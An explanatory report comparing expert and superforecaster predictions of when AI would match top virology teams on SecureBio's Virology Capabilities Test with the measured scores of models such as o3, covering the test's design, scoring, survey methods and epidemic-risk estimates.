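# Expert forecasts of AI virology capability compared with measured performance

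## The forecast, the test and the order of events

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 accomplished forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level on a test of this skill built by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the forecast and the measurement together that July, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

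### Troubleshooting as a barrier

o3 is a language model, an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text, and often images, to answer questions in words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. By early 2025 few people doubted that they knew plenty of textbook biology. Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, an April 2025 article in TIME magazine, quotes Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio, on what remained unclear: whether models could also give detailed practical help, of the sort that no academic paper contains.

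Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to do next. A written protocol gives the steps of a successful experiment, but a researcher whose experiment has failed must interpret an ambiguous result, often a picture, and choose between several possible causes. Much of what helps is tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and conversation and seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation's own account of its test, says this knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway chats. The writer, a virologist, remembers going to colleagues as a PhD student with photographs of cells and pages from a lab notebook. Some of them had spent two years on variations of a single technique, and some had spent twenty.

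Some of this unwritten know-how could be written down, such as which of several likely causes is usually responsible. Some of it is the bodily skill of carrying out a procedure, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call somatic tacit knowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They point out that question-and-answer tests do not capture this skill. A language model can plausibly put unwritten advice into words, but it can't supply manual skill such as steady pipetting.

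Biosecurity specialists had long counted the difficulty of troubleshooting as a safeguard of sorts. Anyone who tries to make a dangerous virus will probably get stuck and need advice from experienced people, who learned their skills inside institutions that train and monitor their staff. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the specialised training and medical surveillance that researchers go through before they begin to acquire the tacit skills. So few people had the know-how, and the chance that one of them meant harm stayed low. Donoughe told Chow that lack of the right expertise was a major reason for failure in a fair number of past attempts at a bioweapon. A model that gives the same advice to anyone who asks would weaken this safeguard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's statement *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*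 (2025) lists easier access to troubleshooting help among the ways AI could lower barriers for malicious actors.

The strength of the argument is disputed. Donoughe's remark is an informed reading of history and does not rest on a count of cases. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available research in the month the survey opened and judged it to be at an early stage and often speculative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that experts disagree significantly about how much tacit knowledge matters in biology and how far a novice can get without it.

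### Terms from forecasting and testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, used to compare models and people. SecureBio's benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 questions about practical virology problems, most of them with an image. The threshold in FRI's survey question was the score of the best of five teams of virologists on this test, which is much higher than the score of a virologist working alone.

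Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. FRI invited its 22 because they had forecast geopolitics well. They would have had to look up most of what they know about viruses, so they are a useful comparison with the experts. If subject knowledge helps with a question, the experts should do better on it.

The median forecast is the middle answer of a group. It suits questions about rare disasters, where opinions differ enormously and a few very high answers would pull up an average. In a later FRI survey of 77 people, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1% or more and another quarter put it at 0.005% or less, a gap of at least 200-fold. The median was 0.3%, which is a fair summary of the group but does not mean its members agreed.

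A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming that another has happened. The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or about one year in 330. Assuming that language models match the top virology team, their median rose to 1.5%, or about one year in 67. The 1.5% figure does not reflect whether or when they expected models to get that good. They gave dates for that separately, and most expected the higher risk to arrive in the 2030s. By the respondents' own reasoning, the risk was much closer to 1.5% than to 0.3% once o3 had met the condition.

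Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance. Measuring it requires a comparison group, which should have ordinary internet access, as *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommended. A model's own high score does not guarantee uplift, since the user still has to ask a good question, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. The gain can still be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered a set of biology benchmarks, including the VCT, entirely at a computer. Those without language models got about 5% of their answers right, and those with them got over 17%.

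### The two organisations

FRI grew out of the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, its chief scientist. In the Forecasting Research Institute launch announcement, it planned to work on problems that ordinary forecasting tournaments leave out, such as very unlikely events and outcomes too distant to check. Its first large project brought together more than 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters to estimate threats to humanity over the next century. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, found that the superforecasters in that tournament generally gave lower odds of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did. It will be decades before anyone can tell which group was right. The VCT question was unusual among such forecasts because the answer came within months.

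SecureBio is a nonprofit that works against pandemics under the motto "delay, detect, defend". Its co-founder, Professor Kevin Esvelt, set out its founding framework in a white paper whose title refers to a future in which thousands of people can release new pandemics. According to 80,000 Hours, its other projects include early warning of outbreaks through genetic sequencing and a system for screening DNA orders. It built the VCT with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. An organisation with that founding premise has a stake in the danger being real. The test's design gives some protection against bias, because practising virologists wrote the questions and other virologists reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

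The two organisations did not work independently. Donoughe co-authored both the forecasting study and the VCT paper, which probably explains how a survey in late 2024 could ask about an unpublished test. This overlap raises the possibility that the surveyors picked a milestone they knew was about to be met, but the survey as a whole makes that less likely. It covered thirteen scenarios of AI capability, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* names only one of them as met by mid-2025 and one more, on long-form questions about biological risk, as probably met.

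### Timeline

- February 2024: Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro. By SecureBio's later reckoning this was the first model to outscore the median virologist on the VCT. The results were not yet public, so the milestone went by unremarked.
- December 2024 to February 2025: FRI ran its survey. SecureBio was testing models on the same skill, and the forecasters did not know it, as TIME reported that July. SecureBio and its partners also sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. In February xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk framework that acknowledged the VCT paper.
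- 22 April 2025: The VCT results became public, on the date that OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives for them. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. o3, which OpenAI had released the week before, scored 43.8% on the whole test.
- 26 June to 22 August 2025: Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Half had language models and the internet, and half had the internet alone.
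- 1 July 2025: FRI published the forecasting study, with the finding that o3 had matched the top team.
- From August 2025: Active Site approached FRI about the trial. FRI then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome, and three months later surveyed them again with the results in hand.
- 18 February 2026: Hong and colleagues published the trial. Language models had made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks, and most forecasters had expected them to help.
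- Later in 2026: Developers were still reporting VCT scores for new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the highest performers, on the text-only questions. It counts 279 questions in the full test where SecureBio counted 322, so scores from different years may not rest on the same set.

The model that reached the threshold was released after the forecasters had answered, so they could not have found its score in January 2025. They did miss that publicly available models had already been ahead of the typical individual virologist for most of a year when the survey opened. Only SecureBio and the people it had told could have known this.

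The virologist teams' score was also unknown. Williams and colleagues measured it only after the survey had shown how much the experts' estimates of risk depended on comparing AI with the teams. The respondents therefore had to guess how long AI would take to overtake the teams when nobody had published a score for either. This excuses some of the error, though perhaps not an error of more than five years.

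### The question the comparison raises

At first, the episode seems to favour measurement over forecasting, because the forecasts were far from the test result. On that view, there is little reason to ask experts what AI systems can do when the systems can be given a 322-question test.

Policymakers want to know how much AI raises the risk of an epidemic, which is the last step in a chain. A model answers questions well, a person with that model gets further in the laboratory, more people become capable of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic becomes more likely. A benchmark measures the first step with fairly little effort. To measure the second, Active Site needed eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions with 153 people. No experiment can measure the last step, so estimates of it rest on judgement. SecureBio also says that its own test "does not measure hazardousness per se".

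How far can expert judgement about AI be trusted, given how it compares with direct measurements where these are possible? One view is that experts who misjudged the pace of AI by years are somewhat less credible about its consequences, including their forecast of a fivefold increase in epidemic risk. The opposing view is that these are different kinds of knowledge. A virologist may have no idea how fast language models improve and still understand very well what would happen if they gave good laboratory advice. The trial came closest to testing this second view, because it depended more on laboratory work than on the pace of AI. In that case the forecasters overestimated how much the models would help novices, so their judgement can't be corrected simply by assuming that it always lags behind the technology.

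FRI told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to survey the original experts again to learn whether they would raise their risk estimates as they had said they would.

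## How the Virology Capabilities Test measures troubleshooting

Sixty-eight virologists wrote questions for the VCT, many based on problems that had held up their own experiments. SecureBio required contributors to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six. It recruited some by email and others at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology.

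### From submission to finished question

A VCT question describes an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Contributors submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts then reviewed and edited each one double-blind, and had to confirm that the answer was right.

Non-virologists then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, fewer than two-thirds of the submissions. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

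*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a later study, provides a rough check on this filter. It gave sixty VCT questions to ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English or psychology. They had up to an hour and a half per question and could use the internet but not a language model. They got 5.1% right, not much better than guessing, which suggests that the answers are hard to find online.

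The filtering also makes the VCT harder than routine laboratory work. According to SecureBio, the test covers the problems that virologists think a person is most likely to get wrong without experienced guidance, and excludes those that were easy to look up. A virologist who answers a fifth of the questions correctly may well solve most of the problems that come up at work.

The questions cover dual-use virology methods, which are used in vaccine research but could also be used to cause harm, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which it covers in a separate test, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of ability with the most dangerous material.

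Most earlier biology tests relied on published information. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one of them, ProtocolQA, was made by changing or removing steps in published laboratory protocols, and the model has to identify which step needs fixing. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these planted errors resemble the ones people really make. They add that anyone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. They similarly criticize another common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because its questions remind them of a science quiz. They consider the VCT substantially more informative than either, mainly because it targets tacit knowledge.

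### Why a near miss scores zero

SecureBio designed the questions to work in three formats. A test-taker can pick the one correct answer from a list, pick every correct statement from a list (multiple-response), or write an answer that a grader marks against a rubric. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format and used it to test the virologists.

In a hypothetical question with five statements, labelled A to E, of which A, C and D are true, only the answer "A, C and D" would earn the point. Someone who picked only A and C, or who picked A, C, D and E, would score zero.

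Guessing rarely works on the VCT because an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, each either selected or not, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible answers, or 31 if at least one statement is true. A blind guess therefore succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary question with five options and one correct answer. VCT questions have between four and ten statements, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,023. AI Frontiers described the VCT as 322 multiple-choice questions, which could lead a reader to think that guessing would earn a quarter of the points.

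Exact matching also magnifies differences in skill. If a test-taker judges each of the five statements independently and is right about each one 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is about 22% (0.74⁵), which is very close to the virologists' average. At 85% per statement, the chance rises to about 44%, very close to o3's score. This calculation is only an illustration, since real questions vary in length and a person's errors on one question tend to be related. Still, a model with double the virologists' score does not necessarily know twice as much virology, and may just be somewhat more reliable on each statement.

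The VCT gives no credit for partly correct answers, and there is a practical case for this. Bryce Cai of SecureBio's AI team explains in a talk that test-takers must identify which factors in a failed experiment matter and which do not (Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). A researcher who changes the right thing and also something irrelevant may lose time and learn little about the cause. But partly correct advice is often useful in real life.

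The novice study therefore also used a more lenient measure, edit distance, which counts the statements a test-taker would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. In the invented question, "A and C" has an edit distance of one. Novices with language models came closer to the correct answers than novices without them on this measure too, at every point where the researchers checked, so strict scoring did not create the gap between the groups.

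Scores are comparable only when people and models answer the same questions in the same format, and developers do not always use the full set. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses only the 101 text-only questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score was 40%, nearly twice the average on the VCT. "Above the human baseline" therefore means different things in different documents. SecureBio now runs every model through the same pipeline with identical settings and publishes the results on a dashboard, which makes comparisons between models more reliable.

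### The individual baseline and the percentile

To find out how well people do, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, nobody received a question they had helped write or review. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score was 22.1%.

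That figure is surprisingly low for specialists answering questions in their own fields. The test's design explains much of it, because a virologist who correctly judged four statements out of five scored zero, and people with a search engine had already failed to answer the questions. Virology is also so specialised that a person can know a method well without ever having met the particular failure in the question.

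SecureBio gives each model a percentile, which is the share of virologists it outscores. It compares the model with each virologist only on the questions that virologist answered. If a virologist got 5 of 20 questions right and the model got 9 of the same 20, the model outscored that virologist. A model that outscores nine virologists out of ten is at the 90th percentile. SecureBio uses this method because the virologists each answered a different selection of questions, so comparing their average score with a model's score on the whole test would be unfair.

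On this measure, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers put o3 at the 95th percentile on the day the results came out. It also counted 57 contributing virologists, while SecureBio counts 68; the lower count may cover only those whose questions made the final set.

A percentile can mislead because it shows how many people a model outscores but not by how much, so a model can rank at the top and still get many questions wrong. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the VCT while answering 52.0% of the questions correctly (SecureBio's assessment of the model). Percentiles are also unreliable when an expert has answered only a few questions. On a different SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the only expert the same model did not outscore had answered just two questions in their field.

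Some models refuse to answer questions that look dangerous, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. SecureBio also reports scores corrected for refusals, which cover only the questions that the model answered. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about human pathogens but did very well on the rest. The corrected score better reflects what a model knows, but if a model answers only a tenth of the questions, those questions may be unusually easy. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions.

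### Why single experts miss the consensus

SecureBio had not expected virologists to do so badly. It attributes the low scores to the answer key, which records how a few virologists, the question's writer and reviewers, agreed a problem should be handled. A virologist taking the test has to work out what that group agreed on, which one person does rather poorly.

In the invented question, for example, one virologist might have seen A and C cause trouble, and another might have seen C and D. Each would score zero despite being right about everything they had seen, but together they would get the point. Virologists normally pool their knowledge, but the test rules forbade it. If this account is right, virologists who could confer should score higher than 22.1%.

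SecureBio thinks a language model benefits from many such conversations at once. Its training text includes scattered remarks from papers, online forums and patents, written by far more specialists than any one person could meet. The model can combine these remarks into something close to the consensus of the field, which SecureBio calls "the wisdom of the crowd".

The scores fit this explanation, but models might also have scored well because they are good at exams and pick up on small differences in how people word true and false statements. Ho and Berg supply some evidence against this second explanation. In SecureBio's published results, models did better when they had to write a free answer than when they had to select every correct statement. A free answer offers no statements to pick clues from, so clue-spotting probably does not explain most of the models' performance. However, the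 virologists' baseline comes from the multiple-response format, so the free-answer results cannot show how far models would lead virologists on free answers.

### Objections to the score

SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Ho and Berg also say that the problems are so specialised that they are reaching the limits of expert consensus. Where the models are right and the key is wrong, their scores are too low.

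Errors in the VCT's questions and answer key are unlikely to be numerous enough to matter much. Ho and Berg considered the issue because Anthropic had described the VCT as saturated, meaning that models could hardly score any higher, because they had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, so the VCT could be saturated only if around half the questions were unanswerable or wrongly marked, which is implausible after such extensive review. Virologists also lose a point when their answer is right and the key is wrong, so wrong keys could create the models' lead only if models shared the key-writers' mistakes more often than other virologists do. That is possible where a mistaken belief is common in the literature, since models learn from the literature, but it would have to happen on a great many questions.

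A second worry is that the virologists may not have had enough time or tried very hard. Fifteen to thirty minutes is short compared with the days a researcher might spend on a failed experiment, and an expert answering questions for someone else's benchmark has less at stake than a PhD student whose thesis depends on the result.

The conditions were still fairly generous for an exam, since the virologists chose their own topics and could use the whole internet. Extra time by itself does not seem to help beginners much, since the novices had up to 90 minutes and scored 5.1%, but they are a poor guide to what an expert would do with an extra hour. The scores also do not measure motivation. It seems likely that 22.1% understates what a determined virologist can do, especially one who is free to ask colleagues. It is a fair estimate of what one specialist can offer in half an hour, which is roughly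 the help a researcher gets by asking a colleague in person.

The objection that asking a good question takes skill is harder to dismiss. A VCT question describes the experiment clearly and includes what Cai calls "the necessary information". A beginner with a failed experiment has to work out which details matter, and may leave out the one that would have revealed the answer. Cai also acknowledges that the test is limited to single-turn conversations, with one question and one answer. In practice, a user can go back and forth with a model for hours, which might lead to better help or make an early misunderstanding worse.

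SecureBio concedes part of this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they would otherwise need an expert, and that the VCT begins there. The novice study partly supports this reply. On the VCT, novices with language models scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts in the same study, so people with no training in the subject could recognise and use good answers. But the researchers gave the novices finished questions and did not test whether they could have written them. On most of the study's benchmarks, the best language model alone also did better than novices who had several models to help them.

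The last objection is that answering written questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. Such questions generally do not test manual skill. Ho and Berg also point out that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Questions about failed experiments do not measure whether a person could get one.

They do not think either point settles the matter. In their reading, expert virologists discussing these risks do not treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Not all tacit knowledge is manual, so anyone who regarded tacit knowledge in general as the main barrier should still take the VCT results seriously. Quite a lot of people also already have access to the equipment. SecureBio has some informal evidence that the skill the VCT measures is useful. It asked several of the participating virologists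 whether a model that matched them on such problems would speed up their research, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using language models in their work at the time.

Ho and Berg conclude that poor results on biology benchmarks are more informative than good ones. A model that does poorly probably adds little to the danger, but one that does well might add a lot or might be good at a part of the work that was never the real obstacle. They think a score above the expert baseline is stronger evidence on the VCT than on other tests, because its questions are hard and concentrate on tacit knowledge, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this kind. Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their laboratory trial. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark performance translates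 into real-world risk.

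## How the experts and superforecasters were asked

To connect test scores to real-world risk, FRI asked respondents to forecast how likely a human-caused epidemic was, how much likelier it would become if language models reached certain scores, and when models would reach them. So far, only the predicted dates can be checked. A forum post, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, announced the study as a preprint, a paper released before peer review.

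### Who answered

FRI's 46 experts included faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a body for people who design and build biological systems), people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. The memo summarising *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* does not report how many experts came from each source or how many declined.

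Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported knowledge of both biosecurity and wet lab biology, which is hands-on laboratory work with cells and liquids. Another 11 (24%) reported knowledge of biosecurity only, and 8 (17%) of wet lab biology only. Most (78%) had a doctorate. The most common field of study was some branch of biology (46%), followed by medicine (26%).

This is a sensible group to ask about epidemics, since the answer depends on both how hard it is to make a virus and who might want to. It's a less obvious choice for forecasting when AI will reach a given capability, because FRI didn't choose the experts or the 22 superforecasters mainly for their knowledge of how fast language models improve, although the people from the AI workshops had presumably thought about it.

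FRI also did not report how many of the 46 were virologists. A yeast geneticist has wet lab expertise but may never have had to work out why a virus failed to grow. FRI's later survey about the laboratory trial had a separate group of virologists, so Parry and colleagues could compare them with the other respondents, which is not possible with the 2025 survey.

The recruitment could have biased the answers in more than one direction. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or study the subject for a living, probably worry about it more than the average biologist does. They may also follow AI more closely and expect it to improve sooner. Laboratory faculty have more recent experience of failed experiments and might doubt that a chatbot could help with them. Without knowing how many participants came from each source, it is hard to say which influence was stronger.

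### Thirteen imagined capabilities

Each respondent estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. FRI then described thirteen scenarios in which language models had achieved a particular result on some evaluation, and asked for the estimate again under each one.

The summary memo charts six of the thirteen, and FRI describes only a few in words. One is matching the top virology team on the VCT, and another is strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk. FRI also asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to produce live influenza virus. These influenza scenarios are about what people manage to do with a model's help, which is much closer to the danger than how well a model answers test questions.

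All the scenarios were dated to the first quarter of 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) worded the date in two ways. In the memo, the results are "achieved" in that quarter. In FRI's announcement, the evaluation is "performed" in that quarter, so the model could have had the ability for some time before. The difference probably matters little for the risk estimates, because either way malicious users would have had the better models for about two years by the end of the first quarter of 2028.

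Most respondents did not expect models to beat the top team until after 2030, so FRI was asking them to imagine a world where AI was at least four years ahead of their expectations. A respondent could consider only the effect of better troubleshooting advice. Or they could reason that if models were this good by early 2026, AI must be progressing much faster than they had thought, and other things about 2028 would be different too. Both approaches are reasonable, but the second produces a bigger change in the risk estimate, and readers can't tell from the estimate alone which one a respondent used.

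In the last part of the survey, respondents assumed that AI had given non-experts the influenza capability and estimated the risk again with safeguards in place. Under one package of safeguards, developers would keep the most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would add protection against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Under the other, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. FRI also asked about both packages together.

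If FRI asked for a risk and a date under each of the thirteen scenarios, each respondent made 26 estimates, plus the starting estimate and the answers on safeguards. The VCT date, which later received most of the attention, would have been one of about thirty answers.

### The wording of the VCT question

According to the chart caption in FRI's memo, respondents forecast when AI "will outperform the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists". The memo does not include the full question, so respondents may have read a more detailed version.

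Using five teams is part of the difficulty, because the best of several teams scores higher than a typical team, and the gap grows with the number of teams. If team scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average.) Suppose teams of virologists average 30% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of five would then average about 37%, and the best of ten about 39%. Luck also affects the best score, particularly with so few teams, so five other teams could have set a noticeably higher or lower bar.

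A respondent therefore had to guess how well teams of virologists would score, how much better the best team would do than the others, and how soon models would match that team. Someone could be right about AI progress and still give a late date because they overestimated the virologists. Overestimating them would have been natural, since few people would expect specialists working alone to get only about a fifth of the questions right.

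FRI also refers to models matching the top team when describing the risk question, but to models outperforming it when describing the timing question. The difference is small on a test with hundreds of questions, but a model with exactly the team's score would meet only the first condition.

TIME's looser paraphrase changes the question much more. It reported that most respondents did not expect AI to surpass "human performance" on the test until after 2030. Readers could easily take that to mean the performance of an ordinary virologist, which models had already passed before the survey began. The respondents' answers were only about the best team, so they can't be used to work out when anyone thought a model would overtake a single specialist.

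FRI's caption also does not specify whether the date is when a model is trained, when it is released, or when someone publishes its score. These dates can be more than a year apart, as they were for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nor is it clear whether a model that a company keeps for internal use would count. A year's ambiguity matters little for forecasts in the 2030s.

### What respondents knew, and what FRI has not reported

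Respondents had no published VCT scores for models or teams to consult. FRI's summary memo and announcement do not mention whether FRI described the VCT to them, showed them sample questions, or gave them any information about what current models could do.

That second omission makes the dates harder to interpret. Respondents could have used public results as a starting point, since models had already done well on several biology benchmarks, which was one of the reasons for the study. But those benchmarks mostly tested published knowledge, so a biologist could accept the results and still think models were many years away from practical troubleshooting.

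FRI has also not said, in either document, whether it paid respondents or rewarded accurate answers, or whether respondents discussed their forecasts with one another. In the announcement, it lists incentives for truthful long-run forecasts among its contributions to the field, along with "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together on the question that divides them. Its first large tournament put forecasters into teams, where they shared their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The VCT survey may not have worked the same way.

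Accuracy is hard to reward on questions like these, because someone who forecasts that a capability will arrive in 2036 can't receive a prize for being right until then. FRI could have scored the VCT question within months, but it couldn't have promised that when it wrote the survey.

Discussion can make forecasts more or less accurate. Respondents may learn facts from each other, and one who knew about the newest models might have moved the rest. They may also adopt the answer of the most confident person in the group. If the 68 respondents answered separately, some individual errors would cancel out in the median, but errors that everyone shared would remain. Shared errors were quite likely because respondents had the same public benchmarks to go on.

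Parry and colleagues have reported much more about how the later survey worked. Forecasters gave ranges as well as single best guesses, and the researchers scored them on twelve questions whose answers they could check. The scoring method rewards a range for being narrow as well as for containing the true answer, so forecasters could not do well by making their ranges very wide. In the second round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and their estimates of outbreak risk moved into a notably narrower range. Asking twice lets researchers see how people respond to evidence, whereas the 2025 survey, as FRI has described it, recorded opinions once.

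### When they expected the capabilities to arrive

Most experts thought the capabilities in the survey would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent did not expect AI to outperform the top team on the VCT until after 2030.

The text of FRI's memo does not give separate median years for the experts and the superforecasters, or figures for the spread of their forecasts, though the memo includes charts of them. FRI reports that both groups expected the capabilities to arrive after 2030, so neither anticipated the result. "After 2030" is only a lower limit. The median could have been 2031 or 2038, which would be rather different errors.

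Most respondents placed the event after 2030. If all 68 answered, at least 35 did so, and up to 33 may have named 2030 or an earlier year. The group's forecast was far too late, but some members may have come considerably closer. The published summary doesn't identify them or show whether they were mainly experts or superforecasters.

The forecasts also involve two kinds of median. One of FRI's charts shows "the distribution of median forecasts", which suggests that each respondent gave a median date, one they considered as likely to be too early as too late. The group median is then the middle one of those dates. On this reading, someone who answered "the end of 2031" saw a 50% chance that models would reach the capability before then.

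Such a person may still have thought an early result possible. If they made the forecast at the start of 2025 and believed the chance of a breakthrough was the same every year until it happened, they would have given 2025 a chance of about 9%, since that yearly chance reaches 50% after seven years. A respondent who expected steady progress towards a distant bar would have given 2025 a much lower chance. The same result can therefore surprise two people with the same median date to very different degrees, and scoring each of them fairly would require the probabilities they gave to the earlier years.

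The 2030 to 2040 window also covers very different capabilities. A language model should be able to answer a written question about a failed experiment well before it can get half of a group of non-experts to produce a live virus, since the first task is surely easier. Both could arrive within the same ten years, but the window doesn't show how far apart respondents expected them to be.

### What the survey can and cannot show

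The survey is good evidence of what a chosen group of informed people believed in the winter of 2024–25. FRI calls it the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. FRI recorded the forecasts before the VCT results came out, which matters because people who know an outcome tend to remember thinking it was likely.

The survey can't establish what virologists in general believed, because FRI chose respondents for their positions and interests, not at random, and did not aim to represent virology. For its risk forecasts, FRI gives 95% confidence intervals around the experts' medians, which show how much the median might change with a different draw of similar people. By a standard method, the interval for 46 answers runs from about the 16th lowest to the 31st lowest. For 22 superforecasters it runs from about the 6th to the 17th, and for the eight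 experts with only wet lab expertise it runs from the lowest to the highest. Differences between the small subgroups would therefore have to be very large to mean much. None of these intervals accounts for the chance that the people FRI invited think differently from those it did not.

A forecast date doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Suppose three respondents answered 2034. One may have thought models were poor at reading photographs of cells, another may have expected the top team to score 80%, and the third may have assumed AI companies would run out of good training data. A published score for the top team would probably have changed the second respondent's date considerably, but not the third's.

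## What language models scored, and when they passed the virologists

Language models overtook the typical virologist on the VCT in February 2024 and matched the best of five virology teams in April 2025. FRI's forecasters made their predictions in the winter of 2024–25, when models had already closed much of the gap to the teams' scores.

### The median virologist

AI Frontiers reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to pass the median virologist, outscored 67% of the group, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, outscored 53%, almost exactly the median. Cai also described GPT-4o as matching the median virologist. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, answered 33.6% of the questions correctly and outscored 75% of the virologists, according to SecureBio. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December, just as FRI began its survey, and AI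 Frontiers put the model at the 89th percentile.

The February date is slightly uncertain because it is when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, and SecureBio may have tested a later version. Companies often update a model without changing its name, and SecureBio specifies the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives no version for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If it tested a later update, models may have passed the median virologist some months after February, though Claude's result would still put that before the survey.

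SecureBio also rejects reasoning training as the explanation for the early lead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in the autumn of 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was ahead of the median virologist without such training. Reasoning may have helped later, since the reasoning models o1 and o3 both scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and at the 81st percentile it did worse than the older o1.

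### The best of five teams

FRI measured the virology teams' performance only after its survey, in a "baselining study." The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that language models had already crossed the threshold.

FRI's summary and memo do not give the winning team's score, the number of people in a team, the time teams had or the number of questions they answered. Team size makes a large difference to the score. The virologist described earlier, who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, gets about 22% of the questions right. If three such virologists vote on every statement, the majority is right when all three are right (0.74³, or 40.5%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.74² × 0.26, or 42.7%), for a total of 83.2%. The team then gets all five statements right about 40% of the time (0.832⁵). With five people voting, the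 majority is right on just under 89% of statements, and the team's score rises to roughly 54%.

In this calculation, three people who vote score close to o3's 43.8%, and five match the best OpenAI model of mid-2026. Real virologists learn from the same textbooks and make some of the same mistakes, so voting would help them less than it helps independent judges. But they can also talk, and a member who has seen the problem before can persuade the others. The calculation still shows that the score of "a team of virologists" could vary widely, and that conferring can plausibly double a specialist's score.

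o3's result gives a rough idea of where the bar was. If the teams answered a fair sample of the test, and o3 matched the best of them, then the best team probably scored somewhere around 44% or a little lower. That would be about twice the average of virologists working alone. It would also support SecureBio's explanation of the low individual scores, that one person often misses what a group would agree on.

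### Matched or outperformed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used both "match" and "outperform" in its survey questions, and both words appear again in its account of the result. FRI wrote that o3 "can already match" a group of top-performing virologists, beside a chart that compares the April 2025 performance with forecasts of when AI would outperform the best team. A reader could get the impression that o3 had clearly beaten the team.

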